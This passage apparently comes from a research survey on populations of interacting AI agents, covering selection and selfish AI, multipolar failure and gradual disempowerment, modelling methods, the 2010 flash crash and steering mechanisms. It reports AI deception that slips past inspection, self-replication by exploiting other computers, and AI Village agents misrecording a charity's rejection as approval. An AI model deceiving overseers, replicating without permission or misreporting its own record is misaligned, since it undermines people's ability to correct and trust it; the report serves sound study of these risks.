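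The link from earnings to growth is the least tested. Pilgrim and colleagues built it into their simulation by copying the most profitable prompts. Outside such simulations, an agent's earnings normally go to its owner, who may spend them on something else. Estimating ab for any real market would be more informative than further evidence that each link exists.

In the theoretical model in *Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026), the number of agents of each type grows as long as one more agent is worth more than it costs. If extra agents of a type bring diminishing returns and the types influence one another only weakly, there is one best mix. If some type has returns that do not diminish, and types make one another more productive, several stable mixes can exist, and which one the system reaches can depend on where it starts.

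### Does selection make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will produce selfish AI systems. In Boudry and Friederich's reconstruction, he first claims that AI development under economic competition meets Lewontin's requirements. He then claims that natural selection usually produces selfish, dominance-seeking creatures, because altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour. He argues that these conditions are unlikely to hold for AI systems that surpass people in every kind of thinking, so the most selfish systems will survive and spread.

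Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment lends some support to the argument's first premise, at least where people copy successful prompts. Boudry and Friederich accept that the minimal requirements for selection hold but deny that the rest of the argument follows. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce. Dogs went through strong selection, and most became docile because their breeders wanted docile dogs. If customers and developers want obedient systems, competition between developers should produce them, and users would leave a system known to cheat them.

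The word "selfish" also has two meanings. In evolutionary terms, a trait is selfish if it spreads at others' expense, whatever its bearer wants. In the stronger sense, an agent is selfish if it looks after itself. The terse agents that took over the token market were selfish only in the evolutionary sense, since they survived by giving useless answers but were not looking after themselves. An economy full of such agents would serve its customers badly, but the agents would not necessarily resist being switched off. Hendrycks's most alarming conclusions require agents that are selfish in the stronger sense.

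Biologists have continued the dispute in the journal PNAS. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that today's systems are domesticated. The three answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing the fault, but the system will fail about 100 times a day if it handles a million conversations daily.

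Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts the point about outward behaviour but adds that dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less reassuring if inspectors cannot always detect the trait. Suppose exaggerating sales agents grow by 5% per generation relative to honest ones, and inspectors remove 10% of the exaggerators they can recognise in each generation. The recognisable exaggerators then shrink by 5.5% per generation relative to honest agents (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945). Those whose exaggerations pass inspection still grow by 5%, so the inspectors end up selecting for exaggeration they cannot detect.

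Boudry's deeper objection is that deception serves no interest of a language model's own, because the model's future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is plausible if the developer ignores what happens after release. It is less plausible if users stay with an assistant that flatters them and the developer trains the next version on those conversations, because successful flattery would then affect what gets passed on to it. Whether, and to what extent, developers do this is an empirical question.

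Both sides agree that systems that reproduce without human permission are dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and a 2026 study in which language models copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that these abilities did not come from evolution. Copying alone also does not meet Lewontin's requirements, which include variation, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without any source of it. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable criteria that regulators could use to judge when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need such controls.

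### Processes that outlast their members

Selection can also act on firms and ways of working, with the AI agents inside them as replaceable parts. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, developed this idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). A process is agent-agnostic if it would continue with different agents in the same roles, and robust if it is hard to stop. In his main story, companies hand more and more management to AI systems because the companies that do so grow faster. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and people can no longer follow or redirect what the companies produce. Eventually their production uses up resources that humans need to live. Removing any one company would change little, since a rival would take its customers.

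The arithmetic markets are a small example of such a process. No agent in them knew the rule or aimed at the outcome, and replacing any agent left the outcome intact. But the experimenters could have ended the process at any time by changing the payment rule. Critch's conclusion requires that nobody in the wider economy can do the same, or that anyone who can will not act in time.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, disputed this in his replies to Critch. He argued that because owners do not want to die, AI systems that really did what their owners wanted would see the bad outcome coming, warn them, and help them negotiate agreements to avoid it. He expected AI systems to be at least as good at such bargaining as people. On this view, Critch's ending also requires the AI systems to have failed their owners, and making individual systems trustworthy remains the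 main task.

Critch and Christiano disagree about whether good bargainers can reach and enforce agreements before competition punishes those who wait. Human history offers evidence for both sides, since some treaties ended the use of ozone-destroying chemicals and others failed to protect fisheries. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, assistants that served their own users ended up making nearly everyone worse off, which seems to support Critch. However, the assistants were anonymous and could not communicate, so the simulation leaves out the bargaining on which Christiano relies. A version in which the assistants could make and verify commitments would test his reply more directly.

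Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the worry from companies to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human work, taxes and participation. As AI systems take over these contributions, the pressure to look after people weakens, even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys anyone. A government that gets its revenue from a few automated industries, for example, has less reason to listen to voters who no longer produce much. Losses of human influence in one area also spread to others, since companies with more economic power can influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to correct the economy.

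One criticism, which follows Christiano, is that people who own shares in automated companies would keep an income, and people with trustworthy AI advisers would notice their influence slipping and could vote to protect it while they still had the power. States also go on supporting pensioners, who have stopped working. But pensioners vote and live among workers the state still needs, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a state that needs hardly anyone. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some neglect their citizens, while others, such as Norway, do not. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters.

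## How agent populations are modelled and measured

Critch and Christiano disagree about an economy that does not exist yet, so neither can point to a decisive observation. Researchers gather evidence about large groups of agents mainly by replacing the group with its average, reducing the game to a small table of strategies, simulating the agents with language models, or observing a system that is already running.

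All four require a record of who influences whom. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, offers a diagram language for this called Agentology. It has different symbols for agents that follow fixed rules, agents whose output is partly random, and people. Different lines stand for passing on information, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the environment. An analyst can use the last of these to draw the loop in which one agent floods a market and another reacts to the price, which Tian and colleagues' arrows leave out. A second type of diagram shows processes in time order, with dashed arrows for feedback. The diagrams contain no numbers, so they could show that the two booksellers' bots formed a loop, but not that the product of their multipliers exceeded 1.

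### Replacing the crowd by its average

In a mean-field model, each agent responds to the average behaviour of the population instead of to thousands of individuals. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) traces the idea to statistical physics. The equation m = tanh(bm), which describes the pull of the majority, is a simple example. In a mean-field game, each agent also chooses its best policy given the average. The solution is an average that reproduces itself when every agent responds to it in the best way.

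*Graphon Mean Field Games with a Representative Player* (2024) describes the usual way to find such an average. The modeller guesses how the population behaves, computes the best policy for one representative agent, works out how the population would behave if everyone adopted that policy, and uses the result as the next guess.

This procedure can fail even in the crowd of route planners choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. If the modeller guesses that 60% take the bridge, the bridge is faster, so the next guess is 100%. At 100%, the tunnel is faster, so the next guess is 0%, and the guesses keep alternating between 0% and 100%. If the modeller instead responds to the average of all guesses so far, as in fictitious play, the average approaches the equilibrium share of 75%. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) presents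 this method alongside others and applies them to traffic, moving crowds and epidemics.

The answer of 75% is a point where the crowd could settle, but it doesn't establish whether the crowd will get there. When its programs learned too fast, the same crowd kept overshooting and never settled, which a modeller can discover only from the equations for learning.

Small groups also depart from the average. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) proves for one class of games that if N agents all follow the mean-field solution, none of them can gain more than C/√N by doing something else, where C depends on the game. This limit is ten times smaller with a hundred times as many agents. How much departures from the average matter depends on the game. Suppose the bridge jams whenever more than 80% of the programs use it, and each program takes it with probability 75%, independently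 of the others. A model that contains only the average predicts no jams, but the bridge would jam on 23% of mornings with 20 programs, on about 10% with 100, and almost never with 1,000.

Adding agents does not make an averaged model more accurate if the agents react to different signals. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* sorts simulations by what each agent perceives. If all agents react to one shared figure, such as the inflation rate, the averaged model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If each community reacts to its own signal, the error shrinks with the number of communities instead. Ten thousand agents in ten communities then leave about a third of a single community's error, compared with a hundredth if the agents' errors were independent. If agents react only to their neighbours in a network, the error depends on the pattern of links.

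Nonlinear responses cause a similar problem when each agent misreads the signal in its own way, because the average response then differs from the response to the average signal. In a simulated economy whose households copied decisions by a DeepSeek model, the error for the decision to work stopped shrinking at roughly 29 households and stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200. Spending decisions responded almost linearly, and their error would keep shrinking up to about 25,000 households.

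*Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks* (2025) notes that real networks routinely violate the usual mean-field assumptions that there are no clusters, communities or correlations between neighbours. A modeller can split the population into several groups, each with its own average. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) shows that smaller groups contain more similar agents but have noisier averages.

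The method works for language models if their responses can be measured. Flint and colleagues wrote a mean-field equation for the naming game that tracks the share of agents in each possible memory state. Its fixed points include full agreement on either word. For "less" and "more" in Llama populations, both points were unstable, which explains why large Llama populations often failed to agree on either word. The equation does not describe small groups. In GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose across four increasing group sizes from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%, and the equation predicts only the last figure.

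### A small table of strategies

Empirical game-theoretic analysis needs only a simulator and a few complete strategies, whereas mean-field models need a rule for how an agent responds. The strategies may be neural networks that nobody can describe with an equation. Researchers let the strategies play one another many times, enter the average payoffs in a table, and analyse the table as a game. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed the method with his students, partly through work on trading competitions.

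The following payoffs are invented. Two kinds of bargaining agent meet at random in a large market. Tough agents rarely concede and Soft agents concede readily. Each number is the average profit of the agent named on the left.

| | Against Tough | Against Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0 | 8 |
| Soft | 2 | 5 |

If a share t of the agents is Tough, a Tough agent earns 8(1 − t), or 8 − 8t, and a Soft agent earns 2t + 5(1 − t), or 5 − 3t. The two are equal when 3 = 5t, so the equilibrium mix is 60% Tough and 40% Soft, and everyone earns 3.2. The share of Tough agents grows when it is below 60%, because they then earn more than Soft agents, and shrinks when it is above 60%, because they earn less.

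The next step is to look for a strategy that beats this mix, usually by training a new agent against it. Suppose training produces a Reader, which tests each opponent and then holds out only against those that concede.

| | Against Tough | Against Soft | Against Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Soft | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Reader | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Against the old mix, a Reader earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4, which is more than 3.2, so the researchers add it to the table. In the larger game, a Reader does at least as well as a Soft agent against every opponent. It also does better than a Tough agent, except against Soft opponents, and those disappear from the population. The only equilibrium is now all Readers, who earn 5 each. The researchers then train another agent against a population of Readers, and stop when no new agent earns more than 5. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind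 turned this loop into a general training method called policy-space response oracles.

The example shows how much an omitted strategy can distort the result. The first table predicted a market where most agents are Tough, and the second predicted a market with no Tough agents. An equilibrium of the table is an equilibrium only among the strategies in it, so the analysis tends to overstate how stable a population is. Adding best responses reduces this bias only if the training method can find them. For example, the trained pricing agents looked safe from undercutting until Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best plan against each of them.

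Noise in the simulations also affects the estimated equilibrium. If they had given 7 instead of 8 for Tough's profit against Soft, the first equilibrium would have been 50% Tough. If profits vary between single games with a standard deviation of 10, an average over 100 games has a standard error of 1, so an error of this size would be common. Running 10,000 games per cell would reduce the standard error to 0.1 and the error in the mix to about one percentage point. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of strategies. Ten agents choosing among five strategies can form 1,001 different line-ups, and with ten strategies they can form 92,378.

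### Simulated societies of language models

Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released in 2023, does not need the fixed list of actions that both methods above require. Each agent states in ordinary language what it tries to do. A separate language model, called the game master after the referee in tabletop role-playing games, decides what happens as a result and describes it to the agents that could notice it. An agent can therefore offer a bribe or start a rumour without anyone having programmed those actions.

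In a rule-based model, the designer has to write such behaviour in but can also take it out. Shymanski and colleagues chose simple rules for their study of tipping points so that they could remove memory or movement and see what changed. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) warns that realistic conversation can hide the link between what individuals do and what the group does. In a Concordia-style simulation, that link includes the game master's assumptions about how bribes usually turn out.

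Critics have made three main complaints about such simulations. One is that small changes in the instructions can change the results, as happened when Zúñiga Bolívar's request to Claude disguised the game as a real-world scenario. The effect has to be measured in each case, though. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, language models play households that decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* separately varied the prompt's wording and whether the model could reason before answering. The reasoning step, not the wording, produced EconAgent's Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to fall when unemployment rises.

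Another criticism is that a simulated society is often many copies of one model. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.3, then 100 agents provide only as much information as about 3.3 independent ones (100/(1 + 99 × 0.3)), and 1,000 agents provide hardly more. Mixed populations can also behave differently, as in Keppo and colleagues' market, where pairing a patient agent with a Q-learner lowered prices. *Physics of Agents* (2026) used data from more than 10,000 simulated groups to fit a statistical model of how language models revise their opinions, but left communities of different models to future work.

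The most serious criticism is that the tests are often too easy. EconAgent drew attention because it reproduced known economic patterns, including Okun's law, which links higher unemployment to lower output. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* replaced the households with a trivial policy, and Okun's law still appeared. It follows from the accounting, since households that do not work produce nothing. The Phillips curve did not appear under the trivial policy, so reproducing it does provide evidence about the households' decisions.

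*Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) finds a similar weakness in simulators of online debates. At every step, these simulators receive the number of people taking part and sometimes a description of them. Their output may then match the real discussion closely, but only because part of the answer was in the input. They can predict what a given group of people would write but not how many people would take part.

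Shymanski and colleagues cite assessments from 2024 and 2025 that found language-model agents to be inconsistent and biased in social simulations and recommended combining them with explicit models. Flint and colleagues' stored response probabilities are one such hybrid. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* goes further and fits twelve numbers to a household's decisions. This costs a few dollars, whereas a single run with a thousand language models can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. Researchers can use the simplified agents to simulate a society of any size and can change one number at a time, but the agents will not capture what the original model would have done in situations outside the sample.

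### Watching a live system

Researchers who study a live system don't have to assume how agents behave or who takes part. *Structural Divergence Between the Moltbook AI‐Agent Network and Human Social Networks*, for example, compares the links between agents on Moltbook with those between people. The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, is smaller and easier to follow. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes it as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. It began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day. The agents have their own virtual computers, a group chat, email and memory files, and they spend one to three weeks pursuing a goal, such as raising money for charity.

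Observation can reveal chains of events that nobody would have thought to simulate. After the agents built an online tool for checking eligibility for benefits, the charity Heifer International sent them a polite rejection. The agents recorded it in their memories as a sign of approval, and later told other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool for more than 100 million people.

However, the agents' own records are poor evidence. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to save to its memory file, and it condenses the file when the file grows too long. In one game, the group voted out an agent that had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real, but one agent still recorded it as a false claim. A researcher who relied on that agent's memory file would have gotten the event wrong, so studies of live systems need logs of what agents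 did.

### Why agents behave alike

Kozobarich reports that once one Village agent announces that it is finishing for the day, others do the same. They may be copying it, or they may share a habit of stopping early, since several run on models from the same developer. They may also be reacting to the same event, such as the end of a task or of the working day. All three would produce a run of goodbyes in the log.

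The economist Charles Manski analysed this difficulty in 1993. He distinguished three reasons why people in a group may behave alike. They may respond to the group's behaviour, they may respond to its members' characteristics, or they may be similar people or live in the same conditions. Data on behaviour alone often cannot separate these explanations. Manski named one source of the trouble the reflection problem. A person's behaviour may follow the group's average, but that average also moves with its members' behaviour, as a mirror image moves with the person in front of it.

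Agents that influence one another can produce the same post counts as agents that ignore one another but share circumstances. Suppose each agent posts as often as its owner asks, plus half of its group's average number of posts. If owners in a group ask for 4 posts a day on average, the group's average m satisfies m = 4 + 0.5m, so it is 8. An agent whose owner asks for 6 then posts 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10 times a day. Now suppose instead that agents ignore one another, but groups with more demanding owners have more news to write about, which raises each agent's daily total by the average number of posts that owners in its group request. The same agent posts 6 + 4 = 10 times a day, and the group's average is again 8.

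The two cases produce the same figures, however many groups a researcher observes, and differ only if someone intervenes. If the platform hides half of the posts, the visible average falls to 4, and the agent that responds to others drops to 8 posts a day at first and then lower. The agent that responds to the news still posts 10 times a day.

Timing is only weak evidence that one agent influenced another, because a shared event can reach one agent before the other. Better tools each rule out a particular rival explanation. A permutation baseline recalculates the result after shuffling the data, as Li and colleagues did with votes on Moltbook. Suppose two Village agents stop within five minutes of each other on 40% of days. If pairing one agent's stopping time with the other's from a random day gives 35%, their usual habits and schedule explain most of the match, and only the remaining 5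 points need a cause specific to the day, which could still be a shared event.

Swapping one agent's model for a different one tests whether a behaviour comes from defaults that copies of the same model share. If the swapped agent says goodbye as readily as a copy would, the goodbyes don't come from a habit peculiar to one model. Ko and Geiping used the same idea when they made different models debate each other. But a swapped agent also writes different messages, so if its partners behave differently, we know they are responding to something about it but not what.

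Randomising which agents see a message addresses all the rival explanations at once, because the agents that do not see it share the same models and events. The Village's operators could delay each goodbye for a random half of the agents. If 30% of agents normally stop soon afterwards and the message raises this to 50%, the operators would need roughly 90 observations in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level. In practice they would need more, because agents in one chat are not independent and those who saw the goodbye can pass it on. Randomising whole groups avoids this spread but requires many groups.

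Few studies of AI agents have used randomised exposure. *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction* (De Domenico, 2026) argues that understanding how agents interact will matter as much as improving what each can do alone. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) draws on psychology's long debate over whether character or situation explains what people do, and proposes a theory of how the two combine in AI agents. Such a theory would need experiments that vary the model and its surroundings separately.

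The choice of method depends on the question and on how much the researcher controls.

| Question | Method | What it takes in | What it yields | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where could a very large crowd of similar agents settle? | Mean-field model | A rule for how one agent responds to the average | Averages that reproduce themselves | Small groups, separate communities or mixed agents break the approximation |
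| Which of several strategies would survive competition? | Empirical game-theoretic analysis | A simulator and a list of strategies | An equilibrium mix | A missing strategy can overturn the result |
| What might agents do if they can try anything? | Simulation with language models | Models, prompts and a setting | Transcripts and group outcomes | Prompt wording, copies of one model, and tests that any behaviour would pass |
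| What goes wrong over weeks of use? | Observation of a live system | Logs of what agents did | Unexpected failures and patterns | Shared causes look like influence |
| Does one agent's behaviour change another's? | Randomised exposure | Control over who sees what | The size of the effect | Messages leak between the groups |

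## Stabilising and steering a population of agents

An operator who dislikes what a group of agents is doing can try to stabilise the group, so that disturbances die out wherever it settles, or steer it to an outcome the operator has chosen. Slower learning, for example, can stabilise two agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but they will still end up defecting. If a group has settled on a bad outcome, the operator may have to destabilise it before steering it to a different one.

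### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best-known case of a trading pause interrupting a runaway market is from the flash crash of 2010. According to a joint staff report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon. They then fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official report, which begins with a mutual fund group that wanted to hedge shares it owned. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the group's program started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

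This rule created a feedback loop, because the program's own sales added to the volume that set its next sales. Suppose each contract it sold led to five contracts of trading, counting the sale itself and any resales. Each contract sold would then prompt the program to sell another 0.45 contracts, and it would sell about 1.8 times as much as outside trading alone would have caused. Its sales would keep growing without any outside trading only if each contract sold led to more than eleven contracts of trading.

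Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold constantly while holding little, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. Together these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb much of a 75,000-contract order. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 of them. Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

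The high-frequency traders responded to price changes in much the same way during the fall as on the days before, while the slower market makers responded differently. The high-frequency programs may therefore have kept to their usual policies in a market that no longer suited them. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from this analysis because prices and traders' holdings influence each other.

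At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when a cascade of stop orders, which execute once the price reaches a set level, would move the price too far. The limit for the E-mini was six index points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the halt. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. In testimony for the exchange, Duffy (2010) said that the price reopened at 1056.75 and rose to 1097 in the next three minutes. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the fall.

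CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, claims that the pause let buyers in and ultimately led to the recovery. The timing is consistent with this, and the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading stopped, so the price did not recover simply because the program had finished selling. But the company was defending its own safeguard, and without the pause the price might still have recovered once it was low enough to attract buyers. The pause also interrupted the stop orders, gave traders time and gathered their orders into an auction, and we cannot tell from one event which of these mattered.

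Shares and exchange-traded funds, which trade elsewhere, are a rough comparison, and many kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Halting one market evidently did not protect all the markets coupled to it. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule the SEC approved in June, which stops trading in a stock for five minutes on all US exchanges if its price has moved 10% in the previous five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short if major news broke.

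### Pauses and speed limits for other agents

A pause helps if something useful can happen during it. In 2010, other traders needed only seconds to place orders. The two booksellers' bots repriced once a day, so a five-second pause would have made no difference, and even a week-long pause would have helped only if someone had looked at the price. Copies of a language model that stop and resume together, with the same text in their contexts, may continue as before.

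A speed limit restricts how far or how often an agent can act in a given period. If Amazon had limited price rises to 10% a day, the textbook would have taken 97 days instead of 39 to go from $100 to $1 million. The price would still have kept rising, but its sellers would have had eight more weeks to notice. But the limit also delays justified changes. A seller whose supplier doubled its price would need eight days to double its own.

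Speed limits can bind language-model agents too, if the platform enforces them, as Moltbook's limits on new accounts seem to have done.

### Slower and staggered updates

Developers can also change how agents learn. More exploration raises the largest step size at which a pair of learners still settles, and smaller steps keep the pair within that limit. But exploring agents keep choosing actions they rate as worse, and agents that learn in small steps are slow to follow real changes. Among the route planners choosing between the bridge and the tunnel, programs with h = 0.02 would need about nine mornings to get halfway to the new best split after roadworks changed it, while programs with h = 0.1 would need one or two.

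With staggered updates, each program still takes full-sized steps, but only some programs update each day. When every program updates each morning with h = 1, each update multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by 1 − 3.75 = −2.75, so the swings grow. If only a random share s of the programs updates each morning, the factor is 1 − 3.75s.

| Share updating each morning | Factor per morning | What happens near the equilibrium |
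|---|---|---|
| All | −2.75 | Swings grow |
| Half | −0.88 | Swings shrink slowly |
| A quarter | 0.06 | The crowd settles almost at once |

The calculation assumes that a program that skips a morning also ignores that morning's traffic. Suppose instead that each program updates every fourth morning and catches up on all four days. If d is the crowd's deviation from equilibrium, then

new d = d − 0.94h × (the sum of the last four values of d)

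and the crowd settles only if h is below about 0.31. That is stricter than the limit of 0.53 for a crowd in which everyone updates daily, because the programs now react in full to old information. Staggering therefore helps only if it reduces the crowd's total reaction. It also needs someone to enforce it, since an owner whose program updates every day can take the faster route while the others wait their turn.

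### A push that can be withdrawn

A stable group can be stuck in a poor equilibrium. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) considers a large population in which everyone uses a wasteful technology although a better one exists. When a share x of the population uses the wasteful technology, its users earn x − γ, where γ is its extra cost, and users of the better one earn 1 − x. If everyone uses the wasteful technology, each earns 1 − γ, and anyone who switches alone earns nothing.

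The agents are Q-learners, so the share x changes at the rate

x′ = x(1 − x) [2x − (1 + γ) − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

As in the stag hunt, there are two stable points at low temperatures, one mostly wasteful and one mostly efficient. The wasteful one vanishes once T rises above a critical value. In the paper's illustration, the wasteful technology's share falls from 69% to 15% when this happens. Solving the equation gives these figures when γ is about 0.04 and the critical temperature is about 0.43. At a 15% share, the wasteful technology earns 0.11 and the better one 0.85. The designer can then return T to zero, and the whole population will move to the better technology.

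The paper proposes raising the temperature with a tax. Softmax choices depend only on rewards divided by T, so taking the same share of every reward has the same effect as raising T. If the agents' own temperature is 0.1, the tax has to take about 77% of all rewards to bring the effective temperature to 0.43. This heavy tax falls on users of both technologies, but it is temporary. The tax can be smaller when the incumbent is worse. With γ at 0.2, for example, the critical temperature is only 0.29.

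The tax treats both technologies alike, so the designer does not have to subsidise the better one indefinitely, but the method also cannot take a group to an outcome that the designer prefers and the agents do not. It would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no second equilibrium to move to. Agents with a temperature of exactly zero would not respond to the tax, because scaling every reward equally never changes which action is best.

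Leonardos and colleagues proved that the method still works when bounded disturbances, even hostile ones, disrupt learning, and when the benefits of using a popular technology grow faster than in the basic model. These proofs cover Q-learners. Operators of language-model agents have no equivalent T to raise, and would have to make their agents try alternatives some other way, such as through instructions.

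### Paying agents to change

Fines or payments can create an equilibrium that the original game lacks. Suppose a platform fines each agent 2.5 points every time it defects in the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Cooperation now earns more than defection whatever the other agent does. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability y, the fine raises cooperation's advantage from −(1 + y) to 1.5 − y, which is at least 0.5. Two learners will therefore move towards mutual cooperation wherever they start. If they explore at T = 0.5, they end up cooperating in 80% of rounds, compared with 10% without the fine, and each loses an average of 0.5 points a round to fines.

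With a fine of less than 1 point, defection would still be the better choice whatever the other agent does. A fine of 1.5 would make cooperation's advantage 0.5 − y, so each agent would do best by choosing the opposite of the other's action. At low temperatures, the pair would then tend to end up with one agent cooperating for 0 points and the other defecting for 3.5. A half-sized fine can therefore change a situation where both agents do poorly into one where one agent exploits the other.

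A bonus of 2.5 for each act of cooperation would give the same incentives as the full fine. But the platform would pay 5 points a round to a pair that produces 6, and it would have to keep paying, because the agents would go back to defecting if it stopped.

Steering takes much smaller payments if the target is already an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, suppose a payer promises 3 points to any hunter who goes for the stag while the other goes for hares. Hunting the stag is then at least 1 point better than hunting hares, whatever the other hunter does, and the payer pays nothing once both hunt stags. If each hunter's average regret after n rounds is at most 1/√n, each hunts hares in at most that share of rounds. The payer therefore pays at most 600 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.06 a round, and at most 0.006 a round over a million rounds.

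In 2023, Zhang and colleagues studied the general problem of how a mediator can pay no-regret learners to reach a chosen equilibrium. They proved that the total budget must grow with the length of the game, but that the average payment per round can shrink to zero. A learner can exhaust any fixed budget because it can keep straying from the target, as long as it does so ever more rarely. In games with several moves, steering is harder if the mediator sees only the moves the players make and not their full policies. A fixed cap on the payment in each round can then be too low.

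All these calculations assume that the payer knows what the agents earn. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a principal, the party offering the payments, that lacks this knowledge. The smallest payment that makes an agent choose an action is the gap between the value of its best alternative and the value of that action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payment needed to make an agent cooperate is 2 points if the other agent cooperates and 1 if it defects. The principal finds the smallest payment by binary search. It offers a fixed amount for a batch of episodes, then raises or lowers the offer depending on how often the agent takes the action. Once it knows the payments, it uses them to learn which actions are best for both parties together and to steer the agent towards them.

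The batches have to be long because the agent is also learning. Suppose the principal offers 0.125 points more than necessary, and the agent's total regret over a batch of n rounds can reach √n. The agent may then choose the wrong action in up to 8√n rounds, so the principal can count on seeing the right action most of the time only if n is above 256. Testing an offer that is 0.0125 too high takes more than 25,600 rounds, so ten times the precision requires batches a hundred times as long.

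Helou proves that, with one principal and one agent, the losses from this search become negligible per episode in the long run if the agent's regret vanishes and every situation comes up often enough. The simulation tests a fixed subsidy for an action that reduces pollution, so the principal does not have to infer anything. The subsidy raised total welfare and lowered pollution. Helou cites 2025 work by Widmer, Huang and He on steering a large population of no-regret agents when the principal is uncertain about the game.

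The regret condition also rules out opponent shaping aimed at the principal. Without this condition, an agent that looks ahead could refuse an adequate offer during the search so that the principal settles on a higher one.

### Variety among agents

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 100 trading agents run on several models. Each model has a 10% chance of misreading a news item, independently of the others, and if it does, all the agents running on it sell.

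| Models in use | Chance that more than 20 agents sell | Chance that more than 50 sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% | almost 0 |

Going from one model to a few replaces rare large shocks with frequent smaller ones. A market that can absorb 50 sellers is far safer with four models than with one, but a market that can absorb only 20 is worse off, because any one of the four can now trigger more selling than the market can absorb.

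The table probably overstates the benefit of variety, because different models' errors are not independent. In 2025 Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues also reported in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. Both results concern answers to test questions, and agents acting in a market might behave more or less alike than these results suggest.

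Keppo and colleagues measured behaviour directly in their pricing experiments and found that differences in patience between agents lowered prices much more than differences in model size. Variety also helps during training, where agents learned to cooperate with one another only if they had met a mixed pool of opponents.

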